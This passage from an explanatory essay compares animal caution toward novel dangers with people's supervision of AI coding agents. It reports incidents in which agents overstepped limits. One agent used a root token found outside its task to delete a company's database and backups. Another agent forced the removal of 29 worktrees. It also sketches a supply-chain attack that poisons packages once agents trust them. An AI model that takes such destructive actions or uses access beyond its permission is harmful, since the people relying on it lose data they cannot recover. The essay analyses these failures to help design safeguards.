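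Mice seem to make a distinction like this. Akiti's group also tested nine mice that already knew the object but had never encountered it in that arena. Eight were brave and one was intermediate, so their experience had largely carried over. But Shen and Dayan's fits suggest that six of the nine still expected enough danger to begin with cautious visits. The new setting may have made them wary again, or they may have forgotten some of what they knew.

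The chicks generalised safety more freely. Once they had eaten enough crumbs of one new colour, they ate crumbs of other new colours. That suits a chick in a yard where most small things are edible. An agent that generalised in the same way would treat a hundred harmless new commands as evidence that the next one is safe, which is reasonable only if the next one was chosen by a similar process.

An opponent who is watching can defeat any rule that ends caution after a fixed number of safe trials. Shen and Dayan point out that a clever predator would wait until its prey had become confident. Similarly, an attacker could publish harmless versions of a software package until a company's agents install updates without checking them, and then add malicious code. A record of safe trials doesn't put an upper limit on the risk if the danger depends on how much the agent has relaxed.

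### How people relax their supervision

Cohen and colleagues' mentored agent defers less as it learns, but with most agents in use, a person decides when to stop checking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. A summary of the same research, jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, puts the figure at more than 40 percent for users with at least 750 sessions.

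Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5 percent to about 9 percent. They seem to have stopped checking each action in advance and started watching for problems instead. This works for a bad edit to a program, which a user can reverse, but not for a deletion that finishes before the user has read about it.

These figures measure how much people trust the agent, not whether that trust is justified. From 750 sessions without a disaster alone, a user can rule out only a risk above 0.4 percent per session. Users who lost important data early on may also have left, which would make the experienced group partly a group of lucky users.

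Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggested that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". According to The Decoder, Anthropic cited an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But a success rate measures how often an agent finishes its work, not how much harm its failures do. An agent that fails half its tasks harmlessly is safer to leave alone than one that completes 99 percent and wipes a database in the other 1 percent.

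Owners would do better to stop requiring approval for one kind of action at a time than for everything at once. The server agent could read files without asking from the first day, delete backed-up files without asking after a few clean runs, and keep asking before it deletes anything that has no copy. The owner can also decide in advance how a failure will change the agent's permissions. Showing that a risk is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs if none fail and about 4,700 if one does. If the failure came from a circumstance that nobody had been counting separately, such as a crashed database, the count for that circumstance has to start from zero.

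## How cautious exploration fails

A long record of eating frogs safely makes a northern quoll, a cat-sized Australian marsupial, readier to attack the next one. If the quoll has eaten 500 frogs without harm, the rule of three puts the risk from the next one below about 0.6 percent, provided it is like the others. Once cane toads spread into the quoll's range, the next "frog" may be a toad that can kill it.

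### A toad that looks like a frog

Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to control crop pests, but the toads failed to do so and spread across the tropical north. A threatened toad oozes heart poisons from glands behind its head. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) explain in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* that most Australian predators did not evolve with such toads and die within minutes of trying to eat one.

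The predators' caution fails at several steps. A toad resembles food they already eat, so it often doesn't trigger neophobia. Tasting it first doesn't protect them if one bite of a large toad can kill them before they learn to avoid toads. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* reports that about 40 percent of monitor lizards from toad-free areas refused a toad leg, although they readily ate a harmless food, while the rest were willing to eat toad.

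After toads reached Kakadu National Park, quoll numbers crashed and several populations died out. Sean Doody and colleagues reported in 2009 that three species of monitor lizard had each declined by more than 70 percent at their study sites. Ward-Fear and colleagues cite declines of 65, 70 and 77 percent in freshwater crocodiles, although some populations that rarely hunt on land were unaffected, at least at first.

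Observers can miss losses this large. On the Daly River, researchers who counted crocodiles by day early in the dry season found no effect of the toads. Others who searched with spotlights at night, later in the season, found a 64 percent decline. Toads mostly kill the smaller crocodiles, which are hard to see in daylight.

### Teaching quolls with a toad that only sickens

A predator could learn to avoid toads if its first one made it ill without killing it. O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, tested this on young quolls raised in captivity. They gave 31 quolls one dead toad each, containing a drug that causes nausea. The toads weighed less than 2 grams, too small to be lethal. Another 31 received no training. The researchers then fitted all 62 with radio collars and released them where toads lived.

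In a test before the release, four untrained male quolls attacked a live toad through wire mesh. One trained male bit a toad and let go at once, and no female in either group attacked. After the release, the researchers watched four untrained quolls attack large toads, convulse and die within hours. Toads killed at least seven quolls, including five of the 17 untrained males. Trained and untrained quolls came across similar numbers of toads, so the trained ones weren't simply luckier.

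O'Donnell and colleagues estimate that trained males had an 88 percent chance of surviving each day, compared with 58 percent for untrained males. For females the figures were 94 and 84 percent. These can't be true survival rates. At 58 percent a day, fewer than one male in 200 would be alive after ten days, but the researchers found only 13 of the 62 quolls dead. The method can't fully distinguish quolls that died from quolls that left the area, so the researchers call the result "apparent survival". The five poisoned males are firmer evidence. The researchers followed each quoll for only about a week on average, so the experiment shows that training helped quolls through their first encounters with toads, but not how long the lesson lasts.

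Later results were weaker. When Christopher Jolly and colleagues released toad-trained quolls in Kakadu, the main cause of death was dingoes, which the training had not taught them to avoid. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* also cites yellow-spotted monitors that learned to refuse sausages made of toad meat but later ate toads. Their aversion may have faded, or they may never have connected the sausages with toads, since the two look nothing alike.

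Live toads solve the second problem if they are small enough. In 2016 Ward-Fear and colleagues reported offering small toads to wild yellow-spotted monitors just before the main invasion arrived. Nine of the 16 trained lizards survived for more than 110 days, compared with one of 31 untrained ones. By 2024 the team had also released eggs, tadpoles and newly emerged toads for wild lizards to find, and reported similar success.

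The method works by changing the order in which a lizard meets toads. Large adults lead an invasion, and small toads become common only after the adults have bred. A large toad kills a lizard that eats it, so a lizard can learn from its first toad only if that toad is small.

### The crocodile trials

Ward-Fear and colleagues used dead toads to train crocodiles, because crocodiles hunt from the water. In 2021 and 2022 they hung 2,395 carcasses just above the surface in river gorges and waterholes in north-western Australia. They had removed the head, poison glands and organs from each toad and injected its legs with lithium chloride, which causes nausea.

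Each trial lasted five nights. Crocodiles took 92 percent of the toad baits on the first night and about half on each of the last three. They might just have been full, so the researchers also offered chicken necks on the first and last nights. The difference between the two baits was clearest at an isolated waterhole with about 36 crocodiles. From the first night to the last, the share of toads taken there fell from 96 to 26 percent, while the share of chicken taken fell from 92 to 76 percent.

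Crocodiles that have lived alongside toads make a similar distinction without training. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* reports that crocodiles at a site with toads took 19 chicken baits and only 5 toad baits, while those at toad-free sites took 290 chicken baits and 262 toad baits. The crocodiles at the site with toads may have learned to avoid them, or those that didn't avoid them may have died.

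The best evidence that the baits saved crocodiles comes from Danggu Geikie Gorge, where rangers counted the dead ones on daily boat tours. The comparison site, Roundwater, was 5 kilometres downstream and received no baits. The percentages are shares of the estimated local population.

| Year | Dead crocodiles at Danggu | Dead crocodiles at Roundwater |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, before the main invasion | 1 (0.5%) | no count |
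| 2019 | 60 (33%) | no count |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021, baiting at Danggu late in the dry season | 12, of which 3 after baiting | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues write that crocodile deaths at Danggu fell by 95 percent immediately after baiting. That figure appears to compare the three deaths in the last part of the 2021 season with all the deaths in an earlier season. Over whole seasons, deaths fell by about 81 percent from 2020 to 2021, and in 2022 they were still 67 percent below the 2020 level. Part of the 2021 fall may not have been caused by the baits. Crocodile deaths usually begin in July, yet only nine animals had died by the time the baiting ended. Many of the crocodiles most inclined to attack toads may already have been dead by then.

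The continuing deaths at Roundwater are evidence that the baits worked, but Roundwater was a single site with about 22 crocodiles. The researchers agreed to leave only one site unbaited because leaving more would have let more crocodiles die. At the three sites where they baited in the first dry season after toads arrived, they found eight poisoned crocodiles before or during the trials and none afterwards. They could not follow individual crocodiles and did not directly test whether one that refused a carcass would also refuse a live toad.

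The training also needs to be repeated. When the researchers returned to one gorge in 2022, crocodiles again took most of the baits at first, but stopped taking them sooner than they had the year before. Some had probably lost their aversion and relearned it quickly. In waters open to the rest of the river, bait-taking generally declined more slowly, probably because untrained crocodiles kept arriving. Ward-Fear and colleagues recommend baiting for several years after toads arrive.

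### Bait shyness and slow poisons

Rats' caution can make them hard to poison. Fast poisons such as zinc phosphide make a rat ill within hours. A rat that has only nibbled may recover, and it then refuses the bait. Pest controllers call this bait shyness, and it is an ordinary conditioned taste aversion.

Pest controllers can get around this caution by prebaiting, which means putting out the same food without poison for several days. The rats' neophobia fades and they work up to full meals. When the poison is added, they eat a full meal instead of the small first sample that would have saved them.

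Anticoagulants, which came into use around 1950 with warfarin, work without this trick. They stop the body from recycling vitamin K, which the liver needs to make the proteins that clot blood. The rat feels nothing at first because its blood still contains clotting proteins. After several days these proteins run low and the rat bleeds internally.

This delay makes sampling a small amount ineffective, because a wary rat waits only a few hours after a nibble, which is far too short for the illness to appear. The delay also prevents the rat from learning which food made it ill. Rats clearly link a taste to an illness that follows within about six hours. If a rat's suspicion of a meal halved every three and a half hours, its suspicion of a meal eaten four days before the illness would fall to less than one hundred-millionth of its original strength.

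A rat on warfarin usually keeps eating the bait, however, so it may have eaten some shortly before it feels ill. Although the timing would then point to the bait, the rat is more likely to blame a newer food, because dozens of apparently harmless meals have made the bait seem safe. Internal bleeding also may not cause the kind of nausea that turns a rat against a flavour. Meanwhile, the rat has been carrying the smell of the bait home on its breath.

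The best-known defence rats have evolved against warfarin is physical resistance. By 1958 rats on farms in Scotland were surviving the poison, and resistant populations later appeared in other countries. These rats can eat the bait and live, so they don't need to recognise it.

A slow poison leaves time for a rescue by someone who knows what happened. A dog that eats rat bait would not connect the bait with the danger, but if its owner sees it eat the bait, a vet can give it vitamin K before any bleeding starts.

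Slow damage to data follows the same pattern. Suppose an agent installs a program that corrupts a few customer records each day, and the company keeps daily backups for 30 days. Each day without a complaint makes the program look safer. If someone notices the damage after 40 days, every remaining backup contains corrupted records. An older copy kept outside the daily cycle would preserve the undamaged records.

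### A company database deleted in nine seconds

Reports that AI agents had destroyed data were common in 2026 and varied in quality. The best came from the people who lost the data, although even they may not know exactly why the agent destroyed it.

On 24 April the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, an American company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post on X. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes. Botcrawl, drawing on Crane's account, reports that the agent ran into a problem with a credential and searched files unrelated to its task. It found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted the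 data, and used it to delete the wrong storage volume, which also deleted the backups.

Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, later refers to what appears to be the same incident but says the agent deleted the code that ran the business rather than its data. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, after more than 30 hours of disruption. The data deleted at Replit the year before was also recovered, but neither agent had good reason to count on a recovery.

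Deleting a volume is normal for a coding agent, so wariness of new commands would probably not have stopped this agent. But the circumstances were unusual, because a credential had failed and the replacement came from a file outside the task. Either fact was a reason to stop and tell Crane, who says the agent had no permission to delete anything. The agent could also have checked which system was using the volume.

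Few limits outside the agent were working. Hackread describes the token as a root token, which gives its holder full control of an account. If it had worked only in the staging environment, the same mistake would have destroyed test data. The backups did not protect against this deletion because they were attached to the volume. Crane blames the companies that make and connect such tools, and ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes him saying that such "systemic failures" are "not only possible but inevitable". The agent did make a mistake, but a narrower token or a backup stored elsewhere would have limited the damage.

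### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September a developer reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a project on a Windows computer. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats the report as an allegation. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyses old stock-option prices, and most of the work went well. One job was to rebuild a testing environment whose folder contained junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. The agent treated the links as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files.

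*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* adds that the fault was in a clean-up script the agent had written. The script deleted about 468 files a second. An agent that deletes files one at a time might notice an odd name and stop, but a script repeats its mistake until it finishes or someone interrupts it.

The agent was using a test copy, as engineers recommend. But the copy was connected to the original, so an action that should have been harmless was not. Clearing out a test folder would have looked familiar. A trial run might have revealed the problem through the number of files listed, if 48,000 was far more than a test folder should hold. The file names would not have revealed it, because a junction makes the live files look as if they belong to the test folder.

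The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions so that programmers can undo changes. The repository was on the same computer as the files it was meant to protect. SC Media UK reports that the file history was unrecoverable and that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. A limit outside the agent, such as a rule that blocks any script from deleting more than 500 files without approval, would have stopped the script after about a second.

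### Permission without reading

Asking for approval does not help if the person approving doesn't check the request. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one stale worktree (a separate working copy of a project). The agent suggested a clean-up, and Gaubert approved it without checking it properly. Thirty seconds later, all 29 active worktrees were gone, along with every change in them that he had not committed to Git.

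Git normally refuses to remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes, but the agent had added the "--force" option, which switches this protection off. The agent had consulted someone, and there was a limit outside it, but neither prevented the loss. The warning signs were the difference between one worktree and all of them, and the word "force".

Careless approval gives very little protection. For the server's clean-up command, a reviewer who catches 95 percent of dangerous requests is as useful as an equally reliable trial run, and raises the acceptable chance of disaster from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent. If the same reviewer reads only one request in five and approves the rest, he catches 19 percent of the dangerous ones, and the acceptable chance is about 0.12 percent, barely above the 0.1 percent that applies without a reviewer.

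Some users remove the reviewer altogether. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, on a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model would try to set up a temporary folder by changing HOME, the setting programs use to find a user's personal files. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake, a routine action on the wrong target, as with the quoll and the toad.

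### The television season that AI probably did not delete

In October the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, who said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

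*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said a backup had failed. The original footage survived, so editors could put the season together again. Prada's article included both versions, with TV4's explanation under the headline and the AI story in the text.

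TV4's account is better supported because it comes from a named official at the affected company after an investigation, though TV4's findings are known only through the press. This case should not count as an AI agent's failure unless stronger evidence appears. If the anonymous sources were wrong, they may have made the same mistake as a rat that falls ill after a mixed meal and blames the newest food.

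The failed backup is a useful example regardless of who deleted the edit. A 33 percent risk was acceptable for the clean-up command only if the backup was certain to work. If the backup fails one time in 20, the average loss is 0.95 × $2,000 + 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $51,900, and the acceptable risk drops to about 1.9 percent. An owner who has never practised restoring from a backup doesn't know which of these figures applies, and may let an agent take risks that only a perfect backup would justify.

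### Failures, warning signs and repairs

Some of these signs appear early enough to help prevent the damage, while others appear only afterwards, when they can help protect the next animal or company.

| Failure | Safeguard defeated | Visible sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator takes a cane toad for a frog | Neophobia, small first sample, learning from illness | Predators die soon after toads arrive | Small or glandless toads that sicken without killing, before the invasion |
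| Trained predator eats toads again | Learned aversion | Animals start taking toad baits again | Repeat the training, with bait as close as possible to the real prey |
| Rat eats slow poison | Small first sample, learning from illness, copying companions | Rats keep eating the bait while deaths begin days later | Physical resistance in rats; vitamin K for a pet whose owner saw it eat the bait |
| Agent deletes the wrong volume with a token it found | Separation of testing from live data, asking first | A credential fails and the agent searches outside its task | Tokens that work only for the task; backups in a separate account |
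| Script follows links out of a test folder | Practice on a copy, undo | Far more files than a test folder should hold | A copy with no links to live data; a cap on deletions; a remote backup |
| User approves the removal of 29 worktrees | Asking first | The request covers more than the user asked for, or includes "force" | A list of each item and its unsaved changes in every request |
| Agent deletes the user's home folder | Sandbox and automatic review, which the user had turned off | A command redefines a standard folder and then deletes it | A sandbox that stays on; a permanent block on deleting the home folder |
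| Backup fails when someone needs it | Undo | Often none until someone tries to restore | Regular practice at restoring, before anyone relies on the backup |
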